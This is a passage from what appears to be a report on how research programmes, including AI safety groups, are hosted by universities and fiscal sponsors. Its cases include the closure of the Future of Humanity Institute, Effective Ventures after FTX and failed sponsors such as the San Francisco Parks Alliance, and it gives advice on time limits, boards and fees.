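Sandberg accepts a good part of the criticism. In the final report, he writes that FHI did not invest enough in university politics to build a stable relationship with its faculty, and that it seriously misjudged how other parts of the university would receive some of its messages. He recommends finding friendly people who can translate between a group and its host. He also thinks that FHI kept the informal structure of a small group for too long. The operations staff made up for the lack of structure by working extreme hours, and one of them, Tanya Singh, sometimes worked 22-hour days. Ó hÉigeartaigh objected that FHI praised people for overwork instead of fixing the cause.

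The two explanations are compatible. Flynn's 308 emails came after the university had approved a grant it could have refused, so they look more like the result of slow procedures than of a plan to stop the money. But an uncancelled SIM card and some missing risk assessments can hardly explain years of restrictions on hiring and fundraising. The freezes were deliberate, though the affected staff could see only their effects and not the motives behind them. Neglect and rapid growth can explain why the relationship deteriorated. The claim that the faculty set out to throttle FHI is still only an allegation, and Oxford has made it harder to assess by not explaining the freezes publicly.

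### The 2023 email and the closure

In January 2023 Bostrom learned that a critic was about to publish an email that Bostrom had sent to a mailing list in 1996, when he was 23. In it he had written that black people were less intelligent than white people, and had used a racial slur. He published the email himself with an apology in which he repudiated it, but some FHI staff and many outsiders disapproved of the apology as well. The university suspended him during an investigation and barred him from contacting colleagues or working for FHI. In August 2023 it told him that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere, and he returned to his post.

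The suspension revealed a weakness in how FHI was run. Its staff wanted to know what would happen to the institute, but according to Ough, the university would not discuss this with them because it was a matter for the director, whom it had suspended. So for about seven months nobody could represent FHI to the university.

In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at FHI, first heard about the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker who told him he would have to return his computer. FHI closed on 16 April.

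Oxford has said little publicly about why it closed FHI. It told Ough that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close FHI after doing so. Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University* reported that a spokesperson called the decision difficult and thanked the research team. According to Bostrom, the university told him privately that it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI. He asked whether the email had played any part, and the university said it had not. Oxford has not contradicted his account.

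The email cannot have caused the freezes, which began more than two years before it became public. Its effect on the closure is harder to judge. The faculty decided against renewing the contracts only a few months after the investigation ended, and the affair had damaged FHI's reputation when it needed allies. But the university had already severely restricted FHI, which could easily have closed even without the email.

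A lack of operational capacity is a plausible but incomplete reason. After Singh left in June 2022, the faculty lent FHI a part-time administrator who covered only a fraction of Singh's former hours. The faculty had also struggled to process FHI's hiring even before the freezes. But FHI was much smaller in 2024 than in 2019 and should have needed less management. If capacity had been the only problem, moving FHI to another part of the university would also have solved it.

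### The exits FHI considered

FHI's senior staff discussed several ways to save the institute. Bostrom could have remained in charge of research and handed management to a chief executive. This would have dealt directly with Cotton-Barratt's complaints, and it was the only option that did not involve a new host or independence. It might also have been the easiest to arrange before 2020, but during the freeze FHI would probably have needed the faculty's permission to hire a chief executive from outside.

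A second idea was to join one of Oxford's colleges, which are self-governing and have their own money and staff. FHI could then have left the faculty while keeping its connection with Oxford. Senior staff also discussed a transfer with the physics faculty. The talks failed, and FHI's staff suspected that the Faculty of Philosophy had sabotaged them. Ough reports no evidence for this beyond their suspicion, but a plan to move within the same institution would be vulnerable to the host's objections.

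FHI could have left Oxford, as the Centre for the Governance of AI did in 2021. Its staff were reluctant to give up their association with the university, whose name had once protected their work from ridicule, although by 2020 FHI was famous enough to need it less. The disadvantages of staying were also harder to see than the advantages, because they built up gradually over several years.

Bostrom told Ough that he wishes he had "pulled the plug" on FHI in 2019 or 2020, when it had about 40 staff and a major donor. A new organisation could then have started with most of the team. Two years later many of them had left, and an independent FHI would have had to rebuild while negotiating its departure from Oxford. Bostrom has the benefit of hindsight. In 2019 the office was crowded and lively, and Sandberg remembers the years just before the pandemic as perhaps the institute's high point, so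 few directors would have closed it then because of administrative burdens.

Sandberg is more reconciled to FHI's closure. In *Thoughts at the End of an Era*, he compares Oxford to a coral reef full of nooks where unusual fish can hide, and FHI to a fish that outgrew its nook. He believes FHI closed too early, but at least avoided becoming an organisation that exists only to keep itself going.

### The Global Priorities Institute

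A similar group, the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), opened in the same faculty as FHI in January 2018 to study how people can do the most good. According to the encyclopaedia entry *Global Priorities Institute*, GPI started with £2 million from Open Philanthropy and a promise of another £2 million from two private donors. From 2021 it shared a building with FHI.

The two groups also shared many subjects. The Global Priorities Institute's *History of GPI* lists papers on human extinction, the ethics of the far future, digital minds and designing AI systems that do not resist being shut down. Because the faculty housed this research, dislike of the subjects alone is unlikely to explain FHI's troubles.

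But GPI looked much more like an ordinary academic centre than FHI did. It concentrated on philosophy, economics and psychology, and its researchers published widely in peer-reviewed journals. It also trained young economists who went on to universities such as Berkeley, MIT and Chicago. Ough describes it as less zany and more legible to academics. Its second director, Eva Vivalt, came from outside the faculty and took leave from the University of Toronto to do the job, as she explains in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*. Vivalt is an economist, so the faculty could accommodate a senior person from another discipline, at least when she had a permanent post to return to.

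When Ough wrote his article, he could point to GPI as a comparable organisation that had survived the faculty's bureaucracy. But GPI closed at the end of July 2025, after seven years, compared with FHI's nineteen. GPI's history gives no reason for the closure, so the cause may have been money, a decision by the university or by GPI's own leaders, or something else.

GPI's record still counts against the idea that the faculty would have opposed any group working on these subjects, but it doesn't show that FHI would have survived by behaving more like GPI. The two groups differed in their leaders, methods, staff and relations with the faculty, and two cases are too few to tell which difference mattered most. If GPI had an easier time because its work was familiar to academics, FHI would have had to write more journal papers and attempt fewer projects like the COVID-19 forecasts to get the same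 treatment.

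## Shared risk among projects and the failure of a host

The Future of Humanity Institute closed because of decisions its host made about it, but a hosted programme can also suffer when its host supports it. A Model A host is liable for its projects' work, so a lawsuit over one project leaves the host with less money and staff time for the others.

A host is also liable for debts that a project takes on through it. If a project takes a three-year lease through its host and runs out of money after one year, the landlord can still demand the rent from the host. Donors' restrictions give the other projects' grants some protection, and in some places they can hold even against the host's creditors if the host has managed its finances properly. But they do not protect the host's general reserve or its reputation. A funder who reads about misconduct in one project may hesitate to fund another at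 the same host.

### How shared risk adds up

Suppose that a host has 12 projects and that each has a 2 per cent chance, in any year, of a crisis serious enough to bind the host, such as a large lawsuit. The chance that all 12 get through the year without one is 0.98 multiplied by itself 12 times, or about 78.5 per cent. The chance of at least one crisis is therefore

1 − 0.98¹² ≈ 0.215, or 21.5 per cent.

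A project with its own legal entity would face only its own 2 per cent chance of a crisis. Over three years under the host, the chance of at least one crisis rises to about 52 per cent.

The 2 per cent in this illustration does not come from data. The calculation assumes that the projects are equally risky, that their crises are independent and that every crisis reaches the host. Real crises are often linked. If all 12 projects depend on one donor, that donor's collapse may hit them together, and having separate legal entities would not prevent the loss of income.

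On these figures, the 12 projects would cause an average of 0.24 crises a year with or without a host, but under a host each crisis affects all of them. A large host may survive a claim that would bankrupt a small group, so its projects may suffer more often but less severely. A host with good lawyers could also make crises rarer, but it would have to cut each project's yearly risk of causing one to about 0.17 per cent to bring a project's exposure back down to 2 per cent.

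### Effective Ventures and FTX

Effective Ventures, which housed GovAI for about three years after it left Oxford, is an example of this. It began in 2011 as an umbrella for two young projects: the career advice project 80,000 Hours, and Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give to effective charities. It later consisted of two legally separate charities, one British and one American, that worked closely together. By November 2022 they housed about a dozen projects, with a cumulative budget of more than $100 million.

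The two charities' administration had not kept up. Neither had a chief executive, so volunteer board members made the executive decisions. In mid-2022 one in-house lawyer, who had only started in July, covered every project operating in the UK. The American charity had no full-time in-house lawyer. The charities also had no policy for cases where one project endangered the others, for example by attracting bad publicity or running out of money. These details come from Zachary Robinson, who became chief executive of the American charity in January 2023. He had no part in the earlier decisions but shared responsibility for many of the later ones.

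FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and a court later convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. FTX and its foundation had given Effective Ventures millions of dollars that year and had promised more. Two trustees of the British charity also had roles in FTX's philanthropy, Nick Beckstead as chief executive of the FTX Foundation and Will MacAskill as an unpaid adviser.

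Some projects had spent money that the FTX Foundation had promised but not paid. In effect, they were spending Effective Ventures' unrestricted funds, which nobody had committed to them. Robinson called this a clear mistake. A project that spends an expected grant before it arrives can use up a reserve that all the projects might need.

The charities eventually settled with the FTX bankruptcy estate. Robinson (2023) announced in *EV updates* that they had paid $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024) reports that the British charity paid about $4.2 million, so the American one paid about $22.5 million. The other projects' donors did not pay for the settlement, because the money had either come from FTX or came from donors who knew about and supported this use.

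Effective Ventures also hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. After dozens of interviews, Mintz found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known about the fraud. The legal fees for the investigation and related work came to more than $750,000.

### How the crisis reached the other projects

In November and December 2022, Effective Ventures required its staff and board members to get central approval for every public statement about FTX, including forum posts and podcast appearances. The rule applied to every project, whatever its connection with FTX. By February 2023, staff needed approval only for comments on Effective Ventures' legal structure or its relationship with FTX. But some staff were confused or frightened and stayed cautious after the rule changed, so control over statements can influence research even if nobody blocks a paper.

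The crisis also affected where projects could raise money. Effective Ventures began checking the background of anyone likely to give more than $50,000 and kept a central list of people whose money it would refuse. It listed some people because of public reports of misconduct and others because of broader judgements about their character. At least one project decided not to approach a donor as a result. Not every fundraiser knew who was on the list, so a project could in principle spend months courting someone the host would turn down. Robinson thought the checks worthwhile but doubted that they would have exposed FTX, since that would probably have taken an expert financial audit.

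Other new rules were compromises between projects with different appetites for risk. Some wanted as much publicity as possible, while others hardly depended on it, and a minority made grants, which brings its own legal risks. A commenter on *EV updates* gave the example of Giving What We Can, which passes on large sums from donors and so may tolerate little legal or reputational risk, whereas the community health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism, another of the projects, creates legal risk through its work, so no single policy could suit both. According to Robinson, the reforms made different projects unhappy in different ways, and they seemed unpredictable because Effective Ventures had never told projects when they joined how much risk it was prepared to take.

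The projects also had to compete for the boards' attention. For many months, even after hiring chief executives, the boards met for an hour twice a week and spent most of that time on Effective Ventures as a whole. Projects that needed decisions about their own plans had to wait while the boards dealt with a bankruptcy.

### Whether the caution was reasonable

Effective Ventures had good reasons to restrict what people said. Its lawyers repeatedly and strongly advised against public statements. Lawyers for a bankrupt company try to recover as much money as possible, and a careless remark could have helped them. Until Mintz finished its work in September 2023, the charities did not know everything their own people had done. They even needed time to establish how much FTX money they held. Since the projects shared liability, anyone who spoke freely was risking other projects' budgets as well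 as their own.

Robinson nevertheless believed, even at the time, that the policy was too strict. Staff who pressed the outside lawyers for their reasons often found the advice too broad, but few people had time to do this. He remained unsure whether a strict policy had been a mistake overall. It may have prevented lawsuits, but it also damaged trust and made it harder for outsiders to understand what had happened. Shared liability is a good defence of the managers who wrote the policy, but a much weaker defence of the structure, which allowed one person's comments to endanger a dozen projects.

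The Charity Commission opened an inquiry into the British charity in December 2022 and published its findings in May 2024. It concluded that the trustees had "acted diligently and quickly" after FTX collapsed. They had reported the problem within eight days of the bankruptcy, set the FTX money aside and excluded the two trustees with links to FTX from the relevant decisions. The inquiry found no evidence of unmanaged conflicts of interest over FTX's money.

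The inquiry was more critical of the period before the collapse. Until October 2022 new trustees did not have to disclose potential conflicts of interest, and nobody had trained trustees or staff to recognise them. The charity had financial policies but did not follow or regularly review them as its income grew, and it had no dedicated finance team until 2022. Effective Ventures (2024) welcomed the report as a finding of no wrongdoing. That fairly describes how the trustees handled the crisis, but the projects had been relying on the host to prevent the weaknesses the Commission listed. The inquiry did not cover the American charity or examine how the crisis affected individual projects.

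### The decision to release every project

In its December 2023 announcement of the settlement, Effective Ventures also said that it would release all its projects, which it expected to take one to two years. 80,000 Hours announced its departure five days later, and GovAI left in 2024.

Most of the projects wanted to leave. Robinson added that separation would stop one project's legal, financial or reputational trouble from spreading to the others, and that smaller organisations would be less attractive targets for lawsuits because each would hold less money. Separate boards could also supervise each project more closely. Some people suspected that the regulator had demanded the change, but Rob Gledhill of Effective Ventures replied under *EV updates* that the Charity Commission had not encouraged it.

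Effective Ventures might have kept the projects together by giving each one its own company, as Chiodini and Colvin suggest for risky projects. When a commenter proposed something similar, modelled on Google's parent company, Alphabet, another replied that the protection would work only if the projects were truly separate from Effective Ventures. That much separation would have removed most of the benefit of central administration. This seems right for a host that wants to employ everyone and approve their statements.

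Robinson still thought that fiscal sponsorship could be good if the sponsor did it properly, that there was real demand for it, and that someone should probably start a new sponsor. He preferred this to reforming Effective Ventures, partly because a new sponsor might avoid having two boards and two chief executives. He also admitted that running their own operations would be a burden for some projects, especially small ones.

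### A host that closed with notice

Effective Ventures gave its projects a year or more to leave. On 28 February 2024, Open Collective Foundation, a US fiscal sponsor, told more than 600 groups that it would dissolve by the end of the year. Strode (2024) explained on its behalf in *ANNOUNCEMENT* that the foundation had tripled in size during the COVID-19 pandemic without building the systems it needed, and could not afford to correct this.

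In an email to the groups, Strode gave 15 March as the last day to receive donations, 30 June as the last day to have employees and 30 September as the last day to spend or transfer money. Groups had 16 days to find another sponsor before they had to stop fundraising. They could move to a new sponsor, transfer their funds to another charity, or spend their remaining money and close.

After the programme ended, Acuay and Westdijk (2024) reported in *An update from Open Collective Foundation’s Board of Directors* that many groups had moved to new sponsors or set up their own charities, but many others had to stop work. The update gave no figures for either outcome.

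A related sponsor, Open Source Collective, carried on as usual because it was a separate legal entity with its own accounts, staff and board. This separation protected the money of the projects it hosted, but the similar names caused enough worry that it had to reassure those projects. One of them, the operating system Solus, passed the message on to its users.

### Hosts that lost their projects' money

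An orderly closure leaves each project's money intact, but money can also go missing without anyone stealing it. A sponsor usually keeps many projects' funds together and records each project's share in its books. If one project has $50,000 and another has overspent by $20,000, the bank account holds only $30,000, and nobody notices a problem until the first project tries to spend more than that.

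Something similar happened at the Federation of Neighborhood Centers in Philadelphia. According to Philadelphia Magazine's *Why Are So Many Philadelphia Nonprofits Falling Apart?* (2026), the federation charged small community groups 10 per cent of their grants, and the number of groups it sponsored grew from about 45 in 2021 to more than 100. From 2023 some groups saw account statements that looked wrong, and others missed payroll. By late summer 2025 the federation had frozen payments, and it ended its sponsorship programme that December.

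Social Impact Commons, a nonprofit that supports fiscal sponsors, examined the books and found that 24 groups had lost $426,081. Groups with money had in effect been lending it to groups without any, with no record of who had lent to whom. Thaddeus Squire of Social Impact Commons called this "robbing Peter to pay Paul" in WHYY's *‘We have to save ourselves’*. Campaigners put the loss at $719,812 across 62 groups. The figures may differ partly because the review counted only groups that were still active.

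By early 2026, 34 of 104 projects had found new sponsors or become independent, 39 had closed or were defunct, and 31 had not yet moved, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Philly nonprofit lost $426,000 meant for small neighborhood organizations* (2026). By December 2026, 18 groups had sued to recover their money.

The San Francisco Parks Alliance collapsed in June 2025 after admitting it had spent at least $3.8 million of restricted funds on its own running costs. KQED reported that it was the fiscal sponsor of about 80 community groups. According to the City of San Francisco, the agreements for many of the funds barred the Parks Alliance from spending them on its staff's salaries or unrelated overheads. The Parks Alliance was also the legal employer of workers at a few of the groups, and those workers lost their jobs when it failed, according to KQED's *Ex-Leaders of Parks Alliance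 to Testify on Misuse of Millions*.

The last chief executive of the Parks Alliance confirmed at a city hearing that it owed community groups "at least" $5.4 million. Former leaders told the same hearing that they had recognised the crisis by June 2024, a year before the collapse, but had not told the groups they sponsored. The former treasurer said they had feared that donors would stop giving if they found out (Mission Local, 2025). Once a host is short of money, its managers have a reason to hide the problem from the people who most need to know.

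Nonprofit Quarterly reported that the International Humanities Center, which sponsored more than 200 projects, collapsed with an estimated $1 million or more in donations that never reached them. The center had probably used much of the money to pay older bills. Two chief executives whose organisations sponsor nearly 500 partners wrote for Candid that rigorous accountability is a cornerstone of sponsorship. They have an interest in saying so, but failures on this scale appear to be uncommon.

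AI safety hosts usually have fewer projects and larger grants than these sponsors, so errors are easier to spot but more expensive. The hosts can still outgrow their systems, as Effective Ventures did.

### The AI Safety Fund changes host

The AI Safety Fund also needed a host, although it funds research rather than carrying it out. It started in October 2023 with more than $10 million from several philanthropists and foundations and from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum chose the Meridian Institute, a nonprofit consultancy, to run the fund. An advisory committee of independent experts would support Meridian's work, according to the Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*.

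Having the Meridian Institute run the AI Safety Fund put some distance between the member companies and the researchers they were paying for. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* described the fund as "administered independently" by Meridian. The separation was only partial, because Meridian also planned to draw on the companies' expertise, as its *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023) explained.

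On 12 May 2025 the Meridian Institute (2025) announced that it was closing. It had too few new contracts, funding for US nonprofits had become scarce, and it no longer had the money to continue. It planned to finish closing by the end of September and to move the groups it sponsored to other sponsors. The AI Safety Fund went to the Frontier Model Forum, which has managed it directly since.

In December 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* listed 11 projects that had received more than $5 million in total. The calls for proposals were issued in late 2024, when Meridian still ran the fund, so the change of host cannot have influenced their topics. It could have influenced which of the more than 100 proposals succeeded, though there is no evidence that it did. The announcement mentions a rigorous review but not whether the outside advisers took part.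 The fund, which the Forum now manages, will spend the remaining money on narrowly scoped projects on urgent bottlenecks in AI safety and security, and will decide what counts as an urgent bottleneck.

The move also makes it harder for Apollo Research, one of the 11 recipients, to reconcile its grant with its rule against taking grants from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Meridian was an independent administrator, whereas the Forum is the companies' own association. The grant does not clearly break the rule, because the Forum is not itself an AI developer and philanthropists supplied part of the money. But Meridian's financial trouble, which had nothing to do with AI, removed a safeguard for the fund's independence.

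### What the programmes could have checked

No ordinary check would have revealed the fraud at FTX, but programmes that asked would have learned of several of the hosts' own weaknesses.

| Question for the host | Evidence to request | Case where it would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Does it hold enough cash to cover all the money it owes projects? | Latest accounts, with restricted funds shown separately | San Francisco Parks Alliance |
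| Are its records reliable? | Statements that existing projects have checked against their own books | Federation of Neighborhood Centers |
| What happens if a project overspends? | A written rule and a named source of money | Effective Ventures, Federation of Neighborhood Centers |
| Do its fees pay for enough staff? | Budget of the sponsorship programme and number of projects per employee | Open Collective Foundation |
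| How long could it operate without new income? | Unrestricted reserves, in months of spending | Meridian Institute |
| Who would take over the programme? | A clause naming an acceptable successor | AI Safety Fund |

Public documents can answer part of the first question. The Parks Alliance's total assets fell from nearly $30 million in 2019 to just over $8 million in 2023, according to tax filings cited by KQED (2025), and its expenses in 2023 were almost twice what it had left. Such a fall can have an innocent cause, such as finishing a large building project, and filings appear late. Comparing what a host has with what it owes is more direct. Shortly before it failed, the Parks Alliance had about $4.6 million in obligations and $1.6 million in assets, so it could not have paid everyone. A project would have had to ask for those figures, and a host in trouble might have refused or delayed,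 which would itself have been a warning.

A host should be able to explain precisely how it handles overspending. NEO Law Group (2025), a law firm that advises nonprofits, tells sponsors to ask what stops a project from spending more than it takes in and where the money would come from if it did. "We would manage it centrally" is a worrying reply because the money may come from other projects. A project joining Effective Ventures in 2021 could also have asked how many lawyers it had, what other posts its trustees held and whether one donor's failure would affect everyone.

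Checking Meridian's finances in 2023 might not have helped the AI Safety Fund, since Meridian had operated for 26 years and blamed its closure partly on later changes in US policy. The fund's founders could still have named a second independent administrator in advance. If no backup has been named, a host that is closing has only a few months to find a new administrator for a programme, and the funders' own association is the easiest choice.

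A new group with no money or reputation may be unable to insist on all this, but it can at least talk to the host's existing projects. It should also repeat the checks every year, because a host can change after the group joins. Zarinah Lomax, whose arts group joined the Philadelphia federation in 2021, was happy with it for two years before the statements stopped making sense. Philly Bridge & Jawn, a cooking programme for teenagers, joined in November 2023 and soon noticed that the federation could send two different sets of financial records within ten minutes. It ended its contract in January 2025 and had all its money back by May, a few months before the federation froze payments.

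## Setting a time limit and building a board and legal form

Hosting is transitional when the host and the programme have agreed how it will end. They need an end date or a set of milestones, a named person responsible for meeting them, and a stated outcome if the programme misses them, such as an extension, a move to another host or closure. Without such terms, an arrangement that everyone calls temporary can continue until somebody objects, as happened at the Future of Humanity Institute, which started with three years of funding and lasted 19 years.

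SparkWell comes close to this definition. Anti Entropy runs it with tracks of 6, 12 and 24 months. Six months is the minimum because a project needs that long to establish its operations and prepare for independence. A liaison meets each team monthly, and the team can follow its progress through milestones for forming a legal entity. Applicants need confirmed funding or good prospects of it, which removes one common reason for missing a date. But Anti Entropy tells projects they will launch their entity "when you're ready", so the tracks seem to be targets rather than hard limits.

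Most sponsors set no time limit. Schulman Consulting's *The Case for Staying Sponsored* (2026), a lesson from a course for sponsored projects, describes compulsory exits as fairly rare and estimates that the vast majority of projects never leave. The estimate rests on the firm's own experience, but survey data are consistent with it. *Fiscal Sponsor Field Scan 2023* (Petkeviciute, Sattely and Squire, 2023) surveyed 100 US sponsors with a total of 12,184 projects. In one year, 442 projects (3.6 per cent) moved out, while 979 closed or suspended their work. One sponsor had 4,952 of the projects, but even if none of those moved out, the rate among the other sponsors was only about 6 per cent. Of the reasons sponsors gave for projects moving out, 49 per cent were that the project had become an independent charity and 28 per cent that it had gone to another sponsor.

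A host can also end an open-ended arrangement when it chooses. Rethink Charity, which is separate from Rethink Priorities, decided to wind down its sponsorship programme in 2022. It said that other sponsors now offered services as good as its own at a similar cost.

### The case for a fixed limit

Supporters of a fixed limit can reason like this:

1. A programme depends more on its host with each year it stays.
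2. Leaving therefore becomes harder over time.
3. Founders without a deadline put off building a board and a legal entity, because the research always seems more urgent.
4. A deadline makes them do this work while leaving is still manageable.
5. So the host and the programme should agree on a fixed limit at the start.

The first premise is sound for a Model A programme, because every new employee, contract, dataset and grant is in the host's name. The second is only partly true. A programme with 40 staff has more to move than one with four, but it can also afford an operations team to handle the move. Bostrom came to think the right time to leave Oxford was when his institute was at its largest. Leaving is probably hardest for a programme that has built up years of obligations and then lost money or staff.

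GovAI's history gives the third and fourth premises some support. Its advisory board gained legal authority only after Effective Ventures announced that every project would leave. GovAI might have made the same change without that announcement, and this is only one case.

A deadline can also lead to a weak board. If the founders start looking for directors two months before hosting ends, they will tend to get people who can agree quickly to join, usually their friends. The new board then takes charge of payroll, insurance and a research budget before its members have read a set of accounts together. Starting early avoids most of this, but founders who are short of time may put meeting the deadline ahead of choosing a good board.

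The host's bargaining position also improves as the end date approaches. The programme needs the host's signature to move its money and data, and a team with two weeks left cannot argue for long about the terms. The host may have a legitimate reason to withhold its signature. According to Nonprofit Law Blog's *Starting a Nonprofit*, a sponsor can in rare cases refuse to accept the new organisation as a qualified successor, because the sponsor alone is legally responsible for transferring charitable assets with reasonable care. The agreement can reduce the pressure on the programme by continuing hosting on the same terms until the transfer is complete, so that the host would gain only a few more months of fees by delaying.

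Some small projects should never leave their host. A three-person team that runs one AI safety workshop a year, for example, has little use for its own audit. Social Impact Commons' *Possible Futures*, a draft position paper, rejects the claim that an independent mission requires a separate legal entity, and notes that 88 per cent of the roughly 1.5 million US nonprofits operate on less than $500,000 a year. Social Impact Commons exists to support sponsors, so it has an interest in this view, but the City of Chicago also tells projects that many choose a long-term partnership with their sponsor and that staying and leaving both have advantages.

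A project that stays with its host usually has no say over the board that controls it. In the survey by Petkeviciute and colleagues, 74 per cent of sponsors did not include projects in their governance. This hardly affects a workshop, but it is a serious drawback for a group whose findings might embarrass the host.

These objections count more against a compulsory exit than against a deadline for deciding. The host and the programme can set a date by which they must decide whether the programme will leave, move to another host or stay, and record their reasons. A programme that stays would then do so by choice, and could set a date for the next decision.

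### Dates and milestones

A fixed end date is easy to check and can't be reinterpreted, but it may arrive before the programme has money, a board or a tax exemption. Milestones measure readiness directly, but a programme can keep missing them indefinitely. Both sides may be content with that, since the host continues to collect its fee and the founders don't have to spend time setting up an organisation.

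Pentacle's *When to Choose Fiscal Sponsorship Over 501(c)3 Incorporation*, written for performing artists, suggests that a project consider incorporating at $250,000 of annual revenue "and/or" after five years. A research group can raise $250,000 with its first grant, so it should consider incorporating in its first months if either condition is enough, but can wait five years if both are required. Revenue is also a weak sign of readiness, because one large grant does not provide a group with directors or a bookkeeper.

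Combining milestones with a latest date avoids the worst of both. A schedule for a US programme with a 24-month limit could look like this:

| By month | Milestone | Responsible | If the programme misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Advisory board holds its first meeting | Programme director | Host helps to recruit members |
| 10 | New nonprofit has its first directors and bylaws | Chair of the advisory board | Chair reports the reason to funders |
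| 11 | Nonprofit applies for tax exemption | Operations manager | Final date moves once, by up to three months |
| 18 | Decision to leave, move or stay | Advisory board and host | Host stops accepting new multi-year commitments |
| 24 | Transfer | New board and host | One six-month extension if the exemption is late, otherwise a move to another sponsor |

Founders need to apply for tax exemption early because they cannot control how long the decision takes. The IRS reports that it decides 80 per cent of full applications within 191 days, a figure that Nonprofit Issues' *How do we acknowledge gifts when IRS hasn't recognized name change?* dates to January 2026. A nonprofit that applies in month 11 can expect an answer by about month 17, though one in five will wait longer. For the short form, which is for very small groups, the IRS decides 80 per cent of applications within 22 days, or within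 120 days if it needs to look further.

Given these times, a project on SparkWell's shortest track, which lasts six months (about 182 days), would probably have to file the full application, if it needs one, before joining or in its first days. The Astera Institute's guide for nonprofit founders recommends planning to leave a sponsor three to six months ahead, which is similarly tight for a group that needs its own exemption before it can receive its money. According to the IRS's *Applying for exemption*, the agency may shorten the wait by taking an application out of turn if losing a pending grant would harm the organisation's ability to keep operating.

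### When leaving saves money

A host that charges a share f of a programme's budget B costs the programme fB a year. If running its own administration would cost C a year, the programme saves money by leaving when fB is greater than C, or in other words when

B > C ÷ f.

If a host charges 10 per cent of a programme's budget and independent administration would cost $200,000 a year, the break-even budget is $200,000 ÷ 0.10 = $2 million. A programme with a budget of $1 million would pay its host $100,000, so leaving would double its administration costs. At $3 million, leaving would save it $100,000 a year.

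The result depends heavily on the fee. Petkeviciute and colleagues found that sponsors with a fixed rate charged between 5 and 12 per cent of revenue. Those that offered only Model A charged 8 to 12 per cent, and those that offered only Model C charged 6 to 8 per cent. The Astera Institute and Schulman Consulting both give a higher normal range of 10 to 20 per cent. Outside AI safety, Educopia's *Fiscal Sponsorship* currently lists 15 per cent for Model A projects that join after June 2026 and 10 per cent for Model C. NOPI's *Is there a "fee" for fiscal sponsorship?* says there is no fee, but 10 per cent of all contributions will cover administrative costs. Convergence Analysis' *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research* quotes about 7 per cent and a minimum expenditure of $100,000 a year.

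| Host | Fee | Break-even budget if C is $200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ashgro | 5 to 10% of revenue | $2 million to $4 million |
| SparkWell | 7% of funds raised | $2.9 million |
| Convergence Analysis | About 7% of spending | $2.9 million |
| NOPI | 10% of contributions | $2 million |
| Rethink Priorities | 14%, the usual starting point | $1.4 million |
| Educopia, Model A | 15% of revenue | $1.3 million |

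These results fit Schulman Consulting's cost comparisons for several projects with budgets of $1 million or more. The projects' leaders expected to save money by leaving their hosts, but the firm found that their costs would almost certainly rise. The type of fee also matters if a programme leaves with unspent grants, because a host that charges on revenue rather than spending has already taken its share of them.

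This calculation leaves out a good deal, including the rise in administration costs as a programme grows. More staff mean more payroll, more contracts and a longer audit. If administration costs are a fixed amount a plus a share b of the budget, and the host's fee is a share f, the break-even budget is a ÷ (f − b). With a at $200,000, b at 3 per cent and a 10 per cent fee, the break-even budget rises from $2 million to about $2.9 million. With a 5 per cent fee, it would be $10 million. If b is as large as f, leaving the host never saves money.

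Leaving also has a one-off cost. If a programme with a budget of $2.5 million spends $100,000 on lawyers and new systems, and leaving saves it $50,000 a year, it will recover the money in two years. Some effects are harder to price, such as the founders' time, the risk that another project's crisis will affect the programme, and the freedom to publish without a host's consent. A small independent group may also pay more for health insurance than it did under the host, and its premiums may vary more from year to year.

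Policy groups have a further reason to stay with a host. US charities may lobby only up to a limit, which for many depends on their total spending. A programme inside a large host shares the host's limit, so it can often spend more of its own budget on lobbying than it could alone.

Some programmes value the privacy of a host, because US sponsors usually report their finances as a whole, not project by project. This may change. According to the Joint Committee on Taxation's *Description of H.R. 9721* (2026), the bill would require sponsoring charities to report the parties, money, activities, start date and any end date of each sponsorship. It would also impose a 20 per cent tax on transfers by charities that act as mere conduits. Adler & Colvin's *H.R. 9721 Fiscal Sponsorship in the Halls of Congress* (2026) reports that nonprofit leaders have asked for the bill's withdrawal so they can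 help clarify it. The bill passed its House committee on a party-line vote, and BDO's *Proposed Tax-Exempt Transparency Rules Could Reshape Nonprofit Reporting Requirements* judged that Democratic opposition could make enactment difficult in 2026. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in January 2027, but the Treasury is separately planning to ask for more detail on charities' annual returns. If the start dates became public, outsiders could see how long temporary arrangements last.

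### From advisory board to governing board

A hosted programme can start building its governance long before it has a legal entity. Volunteers on an advisory board do much of what a nonprofit's board does, such as giving strategic guidance, but they do not bear final responsibility for the money. Petkeviciute and colleagues found that 31 per cent of sponsors required their projects to have an advisory board and another 32 per cent recommended one.

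If the advisers expect to become the governing board, the advisory period works as a trial. They can review the budget, assess the director and discuss what would happen if the main funder left, while the host's board can still catch mistakes. They may also examine the programme more closely than the host does, particularly if the host's board is as overstretched as those of Effective Ventures were. The trial also helps the founders judge the advisers, since those who skip meetings or never question the director are unlikely to do better once they have legal duties.

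The next step is to choose the new entity's first directors. In the United States and the United Kingdom, the people who file the incorporation papers normally choose them, so the founders decide unless there is an agreement to use another method. The choice has lasting effects because many charity boards elect their own successors.

The board then needs bylaws (in the UK, articles or a constitution). These set how many directors sit on the board, how long they serve, who can remove them, how many must attend a meeting for its decisions to count, and what majority is needed to change the rules. For a research group, they should also state who can dismiss the group's director and whether the board may stop a publication. A founder who sits on the board should not vote on their own pay.

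A board needs conflict-of-interest rules before it takes its first important decisions, because conflicts are often greatest then. One early decision is the agreement under which the host hands over the programme. Directors should not vote on it if they also work for the host or have promised the host's board a quick settlement. An AI safety group also needs its directors to declare any shares they hold in AI companies and any jobs they have or have applied for there.

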